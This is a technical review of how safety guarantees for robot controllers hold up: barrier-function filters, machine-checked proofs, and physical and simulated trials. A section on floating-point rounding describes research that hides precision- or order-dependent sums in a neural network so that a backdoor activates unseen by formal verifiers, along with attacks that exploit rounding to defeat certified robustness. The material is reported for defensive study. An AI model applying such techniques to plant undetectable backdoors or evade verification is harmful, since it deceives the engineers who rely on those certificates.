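A filter can allow for delay by looking further ahead. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) applies the barrier condition to the state several steps ahead, assuming that the command stays constant until then. The designer doesn't need to know the exact delay, but the horizon has to be longer than the delay. In a simulation with a delay of one step, the filter broke the limits with a horizon of one step but kept within them with a horizon of three. In a simulation of a two-rotor aircraft, the filter's model left out the tilting motion. A horizon of 0.04 s was too short, but horizons of 0.1 s for horizontal motion and 0.4 s for vertical motion worked. The method needs a linear model, and its predictions aren't exact because the real filter updates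 the command at every step.

Even a filter that runs continuously can't correct a biased sensor, so a distance reading that is 5 cm too long lets the robot approach a point 5 cm inside the wall. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known bound on the estimation error and considers every state within it. The bound might come from the estimator, but an overconfident Kalman filter would supply one that is too small. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead treats a measurement error as an error in the command and adds robustness terms to the barrier condition. According to the paper, if these terms are too large, the command fluctuates drastically with tiny changes in the state.

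A related method handles disturbances but gives a weaker guarantee. In the wall example, it would subtract a fixed allowance from the permitted speed. With an allowance of 0.1 m/s and γ = 10, the robot stops 1 cm short of the wall, and an unexpected drift of up to 0.1 m/s can't push it through. A drift of 0.3 m/s could carry it at most 2 cm past. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the disturbance.

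Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots...*, applied this method to a 1.8 m humanoid. In simulation, they made its limbs and body 20% heavier than in the controller's model and commanded its hands to trace circles that passed through its torso. A standard barrier filter prevented only about half of the collisions at every value of γ. With a large enough allowance, the new filter prevented all of them for γ up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned. The controller ran 2,000 times a second and the highest γ tested was 50, so γT was at most 0.025, which is too small for the simple overshoot at the wall to explain the jitter.

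The real robot weighed 102 kg, compared with 96 kg in its model. While it balanced on one leg, the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder, as intended. Lee and colleagues tuned the filter by starting with cautious settings and relaxing them until the robot performed well enough. This approach is sensible, but it makes the guarantee depend on the disturbances staying within the range the settings can handle.

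A filter can also estimate the model's errors during operation. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulated a quadrotor about 59% heavier than in its model. An ordinary filter that relied on a backup manoeuvre intervened too late, and the drone came too close to the ground. The adaptive version estimated the unknown parameters, with error bounds that shrank over time, and kept the drone safe within its thrust limits. Those bounds require a model with the right structure, and unmodelled dynamics could invalidate them, as they invalidated the proofs for adaptive control.

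### Motor limits and deadlock

The wall example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To stop from 4 m/s in 0.4 m, it would have to brake at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. If it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 1.6 m to stop, so no command at 0.4 m can prevent the crash. A valid barrier function must therefore include speed, for example by subtracting the braking distance v²/10 from the distance to the wall.

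A quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, which also limits how quickly it can respond. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) measures this delay instead of assuming it. From 108 turning tests on a detailed simulated quadrotor, it obtains a lag of 0.047 s and a maximum turning rate of 3.05 radians per second. At those values, turning the thrust through 90° takes about 0.56 s, during which a drone flying at 2 m/s travels more than a metre.

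Several constraints can also conflict, leaving no command that satisfies them all. Lee and colleagues never saw this on their humanoid, whose upper body has more joints than it needs. For simpler robots, they suggest letting the filter relax the constraints, which often yields a usable command but may lose the safety guarantee.

Even when the filter works as intended, the robot may not finish its task. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter based on a full model of a quadrotor's motion in 300 random simulated environments, each with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles. The quadrotor never collided, though 300 trials can't rule out a collision rate of up to about 1%. Every unsuccessful trial ended in deadlock, with the quadrotor stopped at the edge of an obstacle.

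## Machine-checked proofs and verified software

A safety filter's proof protects a robot only if the mathematics is right, the program computes what the mathematics describes, and rounding errors do not invalidate the guarantee. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq check the mathematics, but the other two conditions need separate work.

### What the checker takes on trust

To use a proof checker, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce Lean to control engineers with a theorem that also covers the robot at the wall. If x(k+1) = c·x(k), with c between −1 and 1, then a state that starts within r of zero stays within r forever. For the robot, c is 1 − a, so the theorem applies to every gain a from 0 to 2. The proof takes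 about two dozen lines, and the kernel confirms it for every such c, r and time step.

The engineer still has to check that the theorem states the right property. This theorem guarantees only that the error won't grow, so it holds even at a gain of 0, where the robot never moves.

Definitions need the same scrutiny. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, warn that a slight change to a definition can make a false claim provable. In their library, a target is stable if, for every region S around it, there is a region S′ around it such that any state starting in S′ is in S at all times in a set I. If the set I were empty, every system would count as stable, even one that diverges, and the kernel would accept a proof of its stability.

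Some surprises come from the language itself, such as Lean defining any number divided by zero as zero. If a robot estimates its motor's strength by dividing the measured speed by the command, a zero command gives an estimate of zero for every motor. Mejari and colleagues formalise an estimator of this form, and the proof that it returns the true value fails without the condition that the divisor isn't zero, which an engineer might have left unstated.

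An author can also assume a statement instead of proving it. In Lean, the placeholder "sorry" can fill in for any unfinished step, but a simple command lists it among the axioms the theorem depends on. Mejari and colleagues' theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds ten axioms about matrix norms to a Rocq proof about neural networks. All ten are textbook facts, but the kernel doesn't check whether axioms are true, so it would also have accepted a false one.

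Finally, the theorem may not apply to the program that runs. Murray's proofs support a certifier written in about 2,000 lines of Python, but the code itself has not been proved correct. Murray checked its core against the outputs of an earlier, verified program and audited the rest. On a robot, engineers can narrow the gap between the proof and the running program by deriving a runtime monitor from the proof, as the ModelPlex tool does.

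### What formalisation found in control theory

Doll and Shames's library contains a Lyapunov theorem, which proves stability using a quantity V that never increases, like the one in the adaptive-control proof. V must be continuous, zero on the target and positive everywhere else. The states where V is below some positive level must also form a compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded). Textbooks usually state the theorem for a single point and a differential equation. The library's proof doesn't require continuous motion, so it also covers digital controllers and systems whose state jumps, such as a walking robot when its foot hits the ground.

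The library's other main result, the small-gain theorem, concerns two subsystems that feed each other. If they amplify signals by at most γ₁ and γ₂, and γ₁γ₂ is below 1, disturbances can't grow without limit around the loop. With gains of 0.5 and 1.5 and no constant offsets, the signal entering the first subsystem is at most 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times as large as a disturbance added there. Textbooks commonly assume that the loop has exactly one solution for every input. The formal proof neither assumes nor proves this, so the theorem holds trivially for a loop with no solution.

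Doll and Shames report no errors in the textbook proofs. Their main obstacle is that Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, has no theorem guaranteeing that solutions of differential equations exist for all time. Without one, they can't yet give a complete proof about the stability of a differential equation's fixed points. Their worked examples are systems such as x′ = −rx, which are much simpler than a robot controller.

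Mejari and colleagues did find a missing condition. They formalised a lemma from Lennart Ljung's standard textbook on system identification, the fitting of models to recorded data. It explains how to recover random noise e from the disturbance v that it causes. If v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t−1), for example, the lemma gives

e(t) = v(t) + ½v(t−1) + ¼v(t−2) + …

The textbook proof reorders an infinite double sum without justifying the step. The formula fails, for example, when e(t) = 2^(−t). Each value is then half the one before it, so v is always zero, and the formula returns zero instead of e(t).

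The lemma holds for all bounded noise. For the unbounded noise that the book allows, it holds with probability one, but not for every possible sequence. Lean's kernel rejected the unproven reordering, and the authors then found the counterexample themselves. Unlike the gap in the RRT* proof, this one requires no change to any algorithm, because the counterexample needs sensor noise that has been shrinking since the infinite past, which no robot has.

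A machine-checked proof can also show that a conjecture is false. *A Categorical Approach to Four Problems in Control Theory* (Borisevich, 2026) refutes one from a 2004 collection of open problems. The conjecture said that whenever some inequalities on a signal imply another, the implied inequality can be proved by a finite sum of the original ones, shifted in time and multiplied by non-negative numbers. A signal that extends forever in both directions, is never negative and never curves upwards must be constant, because any slope would eventually take it below zero. But a finite sum involves only finitely many time steps, and a gently falling line can stay above zero over those steps without curving upwards, so no such sum can prove that the signal never falls.

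Lean has checked this refutation in full, but only parts of Borisevich's other results. In one of them, which constructs an estimator, Lean has checked the general convergence argument but not a geometric property of the specific example. Borisevich lists what has been checked, and anyone relying on a "verified" paper should look for such a list.

### A humanoid's sense of vertical

Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, come closest to a working robot. They formalised part of a published proof for an estimator that tells a humanoid which way is up, using an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a velocity sensor. Let z₂ be the error in the estimated upward direction and z₁ the error in an intermediate estimate. With two positive gains α and γ, the quantity

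V = |z₁|²/(2α) + |z₂|²/(2γ)

never grows. The team proved that the errors always converge, either to zero or to a state in which the estimate is exactly upside down.

The original theorem includes two further claims that Affeldt and colleagues have not yet formalised: almost every starting point leads to the correct estimate, and the designer can make the convergence as fast as desired on suitable sets of starting errors. The parts they did check still rule out the upside-down result in many cases. In that state, z₁ is zero and z₂ has length 2, so V = 2/γ. Because V never grows, an estimator that starts with a smaller V can't end up there. If z₁ starts at zero, that covers every starting estimate except one that is exactly upside down.

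Affeldt and colleagues report no error in the original argument. Most of their roughly 10,000 lines of Rocq supply general theory, including the existence of solutions for all time, which an earlier Rocq development had assumed. The equations still treat the sensor readings as exact and the estimator as running continuously. The proof does not cover sensor calibration or the correctness of the robot's program.

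### Who writes the proofs

AI wrote much of this material. Mejari and colleagues produced their Lean code with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and reviewed the statements. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout, from the key ideas to the Rocq proofs and the Python program, and audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. Neither Doll and Shames nor Affeldt and colleagues mention using AI.

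The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a reader doesn't have to trust the AI. AI can also handle much harder mathematics than this. Mejari and colleagues mention OpenAI's September 2026 proof, formalised in Lean, that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. The remaining human work is mostly checking that the formal statement means what the engineer intended. No kernel checks ordinary code written by AI, so Murray's Python program has to rely on the audit and the comparison tests.

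### Why the order of a sum matters

All the control proofs above use real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Most robot software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 16,777,217.

Suppose a robot counts wheel-sensor ticks in single precision, and each tick is 0.1 mm of travel. After about 1.7 km the count reaches 16,777,216. Single precision cannot store 16,777,217, so each time the program adds 1, the computer rounds the result back to 16,777,216, and the count stops rising while the robot drives on. Adding the ticks in pairs would keep the count rising for twice that distance, because 16,777,218 can be stored. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, would postpone the problem to about 900 million kilometres.

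The same numbers can therefore give different sums in a different order. In single precision, working from left to right,

16,777,216 + 1 + 1 = 16,777,216, but 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218.

A neural network that classifies camera images may add thousands of products to compute one value, in an order that the software library sets to suit the processor. A verifier for such a network tries to prove that every image within a set distance of a given image will get the same classification. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic.

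Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit this difference systematically. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they took a nearby image that almost changed the classification and randomly altered its pixels by up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range. They tried this with 64 images on five implementations of the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Of those 82 cases, 32 came from one fast method for graphics processors.

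Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so this result is not a failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified none of the darkened digits they gave it, so they had to build a special network to make it certify falsely.

### Networks built to fool verifiers

Some verifiers guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program could produce. The short sum above shows how a verifier can be theoretically sound but not practically sound. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 in that order gets 16,777,218 for both bounds, because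 no step needs rounding. A program that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, which is outside those bounds.

Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each sum's value depends on the precision or the order of addition, and that value switches a backdoor on or off. The network was right 98.11% of the time with the backdoor off and 0.11% of the time with it on. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and ran the order-dependent networks in eight software and hardware settings.

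| Hidden sum depends on | Verifier configurations that missed the backdoor | Settings that switched it on |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | any with the targeted precision |
| Order, easy version | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order, harder version | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order, hardest version | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

With the easy version, the network gave wrong answers when it received images one at a time and correct answers when it received ten together, even on the same graphics processor and software library. An engineer who tested the network in batches and then installed it on a robot that processes single camera frames would have had no warning of the wrong answers. No setting activated the hardest version, so the verifiers' failure there is possible in principle but has not been observed.

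The experiment shows that a certificate from any of these verifiers can't be relied on when the network comes from an untrusted source. It provides little evidence about ordinary networks, because an attacker has to plant the sums.

Murray's results are more useful for that question. They concern an earlier certifier whose own program is formally verified and computes with exact fractions. On three ordinarily trained image networks, Murray found false certificates, but only for total changes to an image of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to see. For the sizes of change normally used in testing, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

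Murray then added a million to each value in the last hidden layer of the network that reads digits, and changed the next layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger, for the same reason that the tick counter stuck. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now demonstrably false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of each network's total. These counts are minimums, because the search could have missed some.

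Rounding at these distances therefore poses little risk to an engineer who trains a similar network in single precision, but anyone who installs a network from an unknown source needs a certifier that accounts for rounding errors. Murray's new certifier accounts for them, and it rejected every false certificate found in the study. The share of images it could certify fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits. For small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% with extra measurements in double precision. In half precision, a 16-bit format that saves memory and power, it could not certify any images.

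### Verified systems in use

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and that their developers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three more were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the communication protocols that the proofs covered.

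Some of the bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings, for example that the network would never deliver the same message twice. On a robot, the code that reads the sensors and commands the motors similarly connects the software to its surroundings, so it is a sensible place to start testing.

Verified software has also withstood a deliberate attack. In 2012 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe in *The HACMS program*. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot, using seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. seL4 keeps programs on the same computer apart, so that a fault in one can't spread to another.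 Much of the quadcopter's new flight software was written in a restricted language that rules out common memory errors.

DARPA's hired attackers could easily take over the Little Bird aircraft before it was rebuilt. Kevin Hartnett reports in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that they later had six weeks to attack the rebuilt version, starting with access to one part of its computer system, and failed to reach the rest.

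Six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that one is impossible, but the result is more convincing because the attackers had broken in before. Whether one program can interfere with another is also unusually well suited to proof, because it depends on the code and the processor, which engineers can specify in detail, and hardly at all on wind, payload or sensor bias. The seL4 proof does not cover the helicopter's control law, so it gives no assurance that the aircraft will fly stably.

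## Controlled trials in simulators and on robots

A controlled trial compares results under different conditions, as with the attacks on the Little Bird before and after its rebuild. To test a guarantee about a robot's motion, researchers run an algorithm many times, change one condition and count the failures. These trials are easy to run and repeat in a simulator, but a simulator is also a model and can share a false assumption with the proof.

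### Bug algorithms with a drifting position

Bug algorithms steer robots that are too small to store a map. The robot heads for its target until it meets an obstacle, then follows the obstacle's edge until some rule tells it to leave. The rule in Bug2, one of the earliest, uses the straight line from the start to the target:

1. Drive along the line towards the target.
2. On hitting an obstacle, store the position of the hit and follow the edge, always to the same side.
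3. On reaching the line again at a point closer to the target than the stored one, leave the edge and return to step 1.

The bug algorithm's inventors proved in the 1980s that a robot using it reaches the target whenever a route exists. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) gives the longest possible path as the straight-line distance to the target plus the perimeters of the obstacles. For a target 10 m away behind a cabinet measuring 2 m by 3 m, the longest path is 20 m.

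This bound is correct if the line passes through each obstacle only once. The line can cut all three arms of an E-shaped desk, and the robot may then hit the desk three times and follow its edge for up to a full perimeter each time. The original theorem allows for this by multiplying each perimeter by half the number of times the line crosses the obstacle's edge.

The proof assumes that the robot is a point that always knows its own coordinates. To test that assumption, McGuire and colleagues generated 200 random floor plans in a simulator, each 14 m by 14 m with corridors and rooms. A wheeled robot had 300 seconds to get within a metre of the target. They compared Bug2 with three related algorithms and with Com, a very simple algorithm that leaves an obstacle as soon as the way towards the target is clear. Com is not guaranteed to reach the target, and its inventors had already described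 a layout in which it never does.

With perfect positioning, Com reached the target in about 60% of the buildings, and the other four algorithms reached it in about 90%. Those four algorithms' paths were typically about 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as the shortest route, so some robots may have run out of time in the remaining 10%. These failures don't contradict Bug2's theorem, which sets no time limit.

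McGuire and colleagues then made the robot estimate its position by adding up noisy velocity readings. Every algorithm did worse as the noise grew, but Com declined only gradually. Com did best once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.05, the lowest level tested.

Com uses the position estimate only to work out the direction of the target, while Bug2 also uses it to recognise the line and compare distances. Suppose a robot running Bug2 hit a wall 8 m from the target and meets the line again at 7.5 m. If drift adds 60 cm to its estimate of the second distance, it calculates 8.1 m and keeps following the wall.

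Two of the algorithms, Alg1 and Alg2, also store every point where they hit an obstacle, and reverse direction when they return to one. Their success rates stopped falling at a noise level of 0.15 and rose slightly. McGuire and colleagues suggest that the drift made the robot misidentify new places as ones it had already visited, and that turning round by mistake sometimes freed it from a trap.

Com1 is Com plus a stored distance to the target, which helps it escape from loops. In a separate test with perfect positions but a 6 m error in the measured distance to the target, Com1's success rate fell to about 60%, the same as Com's.

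The simulated noise averaged zero and was independent from one reading to the next. A slipping wheel could instead produce a steady bias, which would accumulate faster. The trial also left out noise in the robot's wall-following sensors. The trial is good evidence that these algorithms need accurate positions, but the noise level at which Com began to outperform the others may not apply to a real robot.

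Earlier demonstrations could not have revealed the problem. McGuire and colleagues list nine implementations of bug algorithms, seven on real robots and two in simulation. Nearly all of them relied on an external positioning system, a beacon or a human operator, which made the assumption true or unnecessary. Only one tracked the robot's position from its own wheel measurements, and that implementation covered just a few rooms.

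### A verified racing car and shiny walls

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested a computed safety guarantee on a physical one-tenth-scale race car that had to take a right-angled turn in a corridor at up to about 2.4 m/s. A neural network steered the car using 21 distance readings from a laser sensor (lidar).

The team trained the networks in simulation and then tried to verify each one with a program called Verisig. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. Verisig divided the strip into slices, usually 0.5 cm wide, and for each slice calculated a region containing every state the car could reach in seven seconds. A network passed if none of these regions came within 30 cm of a wall. With 0.5 cm slices, each of the 40 calculations took between one and two and a half hours on average.

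The calculated region is larger than the set of states the car can reach, so a controller that fails verification may still be safe. Of the 12 controllers that used 21 readings, seven passed. Verisig had not finished checking four of the others after ten hours on slices of 0.1 cm, and it crashed on the fifth.

The lidar model assumed that every beam returns the distance to the wall it hits. On a shiny surface, a beam can bounce away from the sensor, which then reports that nothing is there. The car may steer into that part of the wall as if it were a gap.

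Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. Safe runs, in which the car hit no wall, fell from 109 of 120 with the surfaces covered to 76 of 120 with them uncovered. One verified controller went from nine safe runs out of ten to none.

Ivanov and colleagues' results, regrouped by training method, don't support their conclusion that verification was "strongly correlated" with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. The two methods, DDPG and TD3, both train a controller by trial and error.

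| Controllers | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 unverified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 unverified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 unverified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Verified and unverified controllers were equally safe when the surfaces were covered. With the surfaces uncovered, the verified group did somewhat better, but only because it contained more controllers trained with TD3. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones did much worse than the unverified. The groups are small, and ten runs give little information about a single controller, but nothing in the table suggests that passing verification predicted safety on the real car.

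The covered runs support a weaker claim, that the model was fairly accurate when beams returned properly. Even in the covered corridor, verified controllers crashed six times in 70 runs, although the proof allowed none. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to lidar faults they couldn't eliminate.

How hard a controller was to verify might be more informative than whether it passed. The two verified DDPG controllers needed narrower slices, of 0.2 cm, because small changes in their inputs could change the car's path sharply. Reflections affected both badly. But the four DDPG controllers that Verisig couldn't verify even with 0.1 cm slices had between zero and eight safe uncovered runs out of ten.

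The team confirmed the cause by removing five beams at random near the corner in simulation. The verified controller that had crashed in every uncovered run was then safe in 24% of simulated runs. A TD3 controller that had been safe in nine of ten runs on the real car was safe in 83% of simulated runs. The team tried to train a controller that could cope with such faults but failed.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, returned to the problem with a better sensor model. They used 115 recorded runs of the car to train a network that predicts which beams will fail at each position. A second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the missing readings before they reach the controller. With both networks included, Verisig verified one TD3 controller for the same 20 cm strip. This took 8,236 calculations averaging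 about three hours each, or roughly 2.8 years of computing time.

The new proof depends on the learned fault model. The version that Waite and colleagues used for the proof predicted all 21 beams correctly in 87% of scans. Without the denoiser, it predicted that a controller with no safe runs on the real car would be safe 29% of the time. The team trained the fault model on all the recorded runs, leaving none to test it on. The proof replaces an assumption known to be false with a more accurate one, but nobody has yet tested the resulting guarantee by driving the car with the denoiser.

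*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given controller does in each. The performance gap can be small even with an imperfect simulator if the controller tolerates the simulator's errors. All 12 controllers faced the same corridor and reflections, so the reality gap was the same for all of them, but the performance gap was small for TD3 and large for most of the DDPG controllers.

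### Optimal laps that the drone could not fly

A controller that is optimal for a model often tolerates such errors badly, because the optimization does not reward leaving a margin. Suppose a drone flying at 10 m/s plans to stop in 2.5 m by braking at its limit of 20 m/s². If a weak battery cuts that limit to 18 m/s², the drone needs about 2.78 m and overshoots by 28 cm. No feedback controller can prevent this, because the motors are already at full power.

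*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with three controllers that flew a quadrotor through a series of gates. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it using model predictive control. Contouring control follows a path but chooses its timing during the flight. The third controller was a neural network with no optimality proof. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and earned a reward for getting closer to the next gate.

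The team designed all three with the same simple model of the drone. They tested them from 50 random starting positions in simulation, first with that model and then with a more realistic one that included detailed aerodynamics, and finally on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
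|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

With the simple model, faster controllers finished less often. Even this test broke the planner's assumptions, because the simulator added a 40-millisecond delay and varied the thrust and drag. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

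An earlier team had made trajectory tracking succeed in every real flight by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. The plan was therefore no longer optimal for the drone's full thrust, and the lap took 6.12 s, about a quarter longer than the average in the simple simulation.

Song and colleagues ran two further tests in simulation to find out why the learned controller did better. In the first, they trained a network to follow the precomputed trajectory, as model predictive control does. The network followed it less accurately than model predictive control did, and both did badly in the realistic simulation. In the second, they kept the training method the same and changed only the goal. In the realistic simulation, the network rewarded for progress towards the gates got through all of them, while the one rewarded for following the trajectory failed. The learned controller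 therefore did better because reinforcement learning could optimise a goal closer to the actual task, not because it was better at optimising.

A motion-capture system supplied nearly perfect position estimates in every real flight, so the trials didn't test the effect of estimation errors. The learned controller failed in 15% of its real flights. In a separate test on a more powerful drone, it completed all 15 laps, including three with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply.

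*From Simulation to Reality* (Kellerman, 2026) describes Xiangyiming Kong's comparison of three controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car, which included estimation errors. The simplest controller, pure pursuit, steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead. The others were a standard model predictive controller and a version of contouring control. Contouring control produced the fastest laps in a simulator with noise and delay.

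On the real car, pure pursuit worked fairly well, but at first neither optimising controller could complete a lap at the target speed. The car estimated its position by matching lidar readings to a map, which works badly in a long, smooth corridor. The estimates jittered and arrived 226 milliseconds late on average, during which a car moving at 2 m/s travels 45 cm.

Kong smoothed the estimates with a Kalman filter, predicted the car's current position from the delayed one and penalised rapid steering on straights. The car then drove smoothly under model predictive control at up to 2 m/s. Contouring control still failed, although its calculated path may well have been the fastest. It failed because the car's computer could update its commands only three times a second, compared with 19 times for the other controllers, so at 1 m/s the car moved 33 cm between updates.

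### Multi-robot plans and lost time

Timing causes a similar problem in warehouse planning. In the standard problem, called multi-agent path finding, robots move on a grid. At each time step, every robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and no two robots may occupy the same cell or swap cells. An optimal planner minimises the total number of steps the robots need to reach their goals.

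Real robots take time to turn, speed up and slow down. In the simulations described below, each cell is 1 m wide, and a robot can drive at up to 0.5 m/s, accelerate at 0.4 m/s² and turn at 30° per second. Driving one cell, starting and ending at rest, takes 3.25 seconds. A right-angled turn takes 3 seconds, although the standard model assumes that turning takes no time.

Suppose the robot has to go five cells east and five cells north. The trip takes about 25 seconds with a single turn, but about 60 seconds if the robot zigzags, turning after every cell. Both routes take ten steps, so an optimal planner may choose either.

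In *Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World* (2025), Yan, Li and colleagues built a testbed called SMART to measure such effects. It runs a planner's output in a physics simulator with robot dynamics, imperfect execution and communication delays. They tested it with up to 2,000 robots, whereas earlier tools had handled about 100 at most. They also validated it on real mobile robots.

The same group then used SMART to compare planners in *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025). They found that plans with fewer steps usually finished sooner, but a formula that predicted the robots' average travel time from the number of steps alone was wrong by about 18% on average. Adding the number of turns to the formula reduced the error to 7%.

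In this trial, planners that accounted for turning cut the average travel time by 27–33% compared with the standard model, and including speed and acceleration cut it by another 17–20%. These planners beat the simpler ones even when they had no optimality guarantee and the simpler ones had found optimal plans for their less accurate models.

The better models take longer to solve, and including turns reduced the largest number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%. On the warehouse map, modelling speed and acceleration gave little further improvement, perhaps because the robots' paths shared fewer cells there. Yan and colleagues tested only one type of robot, and the benefit of modelling turns would presumably be smaller for one that turns quickly. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) also used SMART, with a simulated factory layout. Its planner,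 which accounts for turns, cut the time until the last robot finished by an average of 23.3% with 10 robots and 20.2% with 20.

Late robots could also collide. To prevent this, the robots can wait until all of them have finished the current step, but *Should I Replan?* (2026) notes that this makes the whole plan take longer. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of being late at a given step, at least one robot holds up the others at 63% of steps.

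The usual method, the action dependency graph, keeps the order in which robots pass through each cell but not the times. If robot A is due to use a cell before robot B, B may enter only after A reports that it has left. According to *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), this keeps execution safe however long the delays, as long as they are finite. The plan must not put two robots in one cell at once, let them swap cells, or move a group around a closed ring.

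Standard planners often allow robots to move in a ring. For example, four robots on a square of four cells can all move one cell clockwise at once in the model. Under the dependency graph, however, each robot waits for the next one to leave, so none of them moves. SMART avoids this by adding a stopping place between neighbouring cells, which requires robots no wider than half a cell. The 35 cm robots in these tests meet that requirement.

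This safety guarantee carries over to real robots better than the optimality guarantee because it doesn't depend on timing. But it assumes that a robot reports leaving a cell only after it has left. A breakdown also violates the condition of finite delay, and every robot due to follow the broken one through a cell will wait until someone intervenes. The method makes robots wait in normal operation too. *WinkTPG* (2025) points out that a robot can't start moving in anticipation of a cell becoming free, and that slow messages to and from the central server lengthen the wait. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) extends such tests to fleets that keep receiving new tasks.

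### A thousand Kilobots

In 2014 a team at Harvard tested a proven algorithm on 1,024 physical robots called Kilobots. Each one moves using two vibrating motors and exchanges infrared messages with neighbours up to 10 cm away. It can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

The robots start packed together, and every robot has the same program and a picture of the target shape. A person places four seed robots beside the group to mark where the shape should form. Robots on the outer edge of the group then move around it, one after another, until they reach the seeds. A moving robot calculates its position from its distances to at least three robots that are not in a straight line and already know their own positions. Once inside the target shape, it continues along the edge of the robots already there and stops when it is about to leave the shape or is next to a robot in the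 same layer. The team proved that this procedure forms any connected shape without holes, subject to some restrictions.

The proof assumes idealised robots. A real robot's motor can jam, leaving it stationary and blocking the robots behind it. A passing robot can also push one that has already stopped, and the stopped robot then transmits the wrong position to others. Such faults are rare for any one robot, but a large group will almost certainly have some. If each robot had a 1% chance of jamming during a run, a group of 30 would finish about 74% of its runs without a jam, and a group of 1,024 would finish only about one in 30,000.

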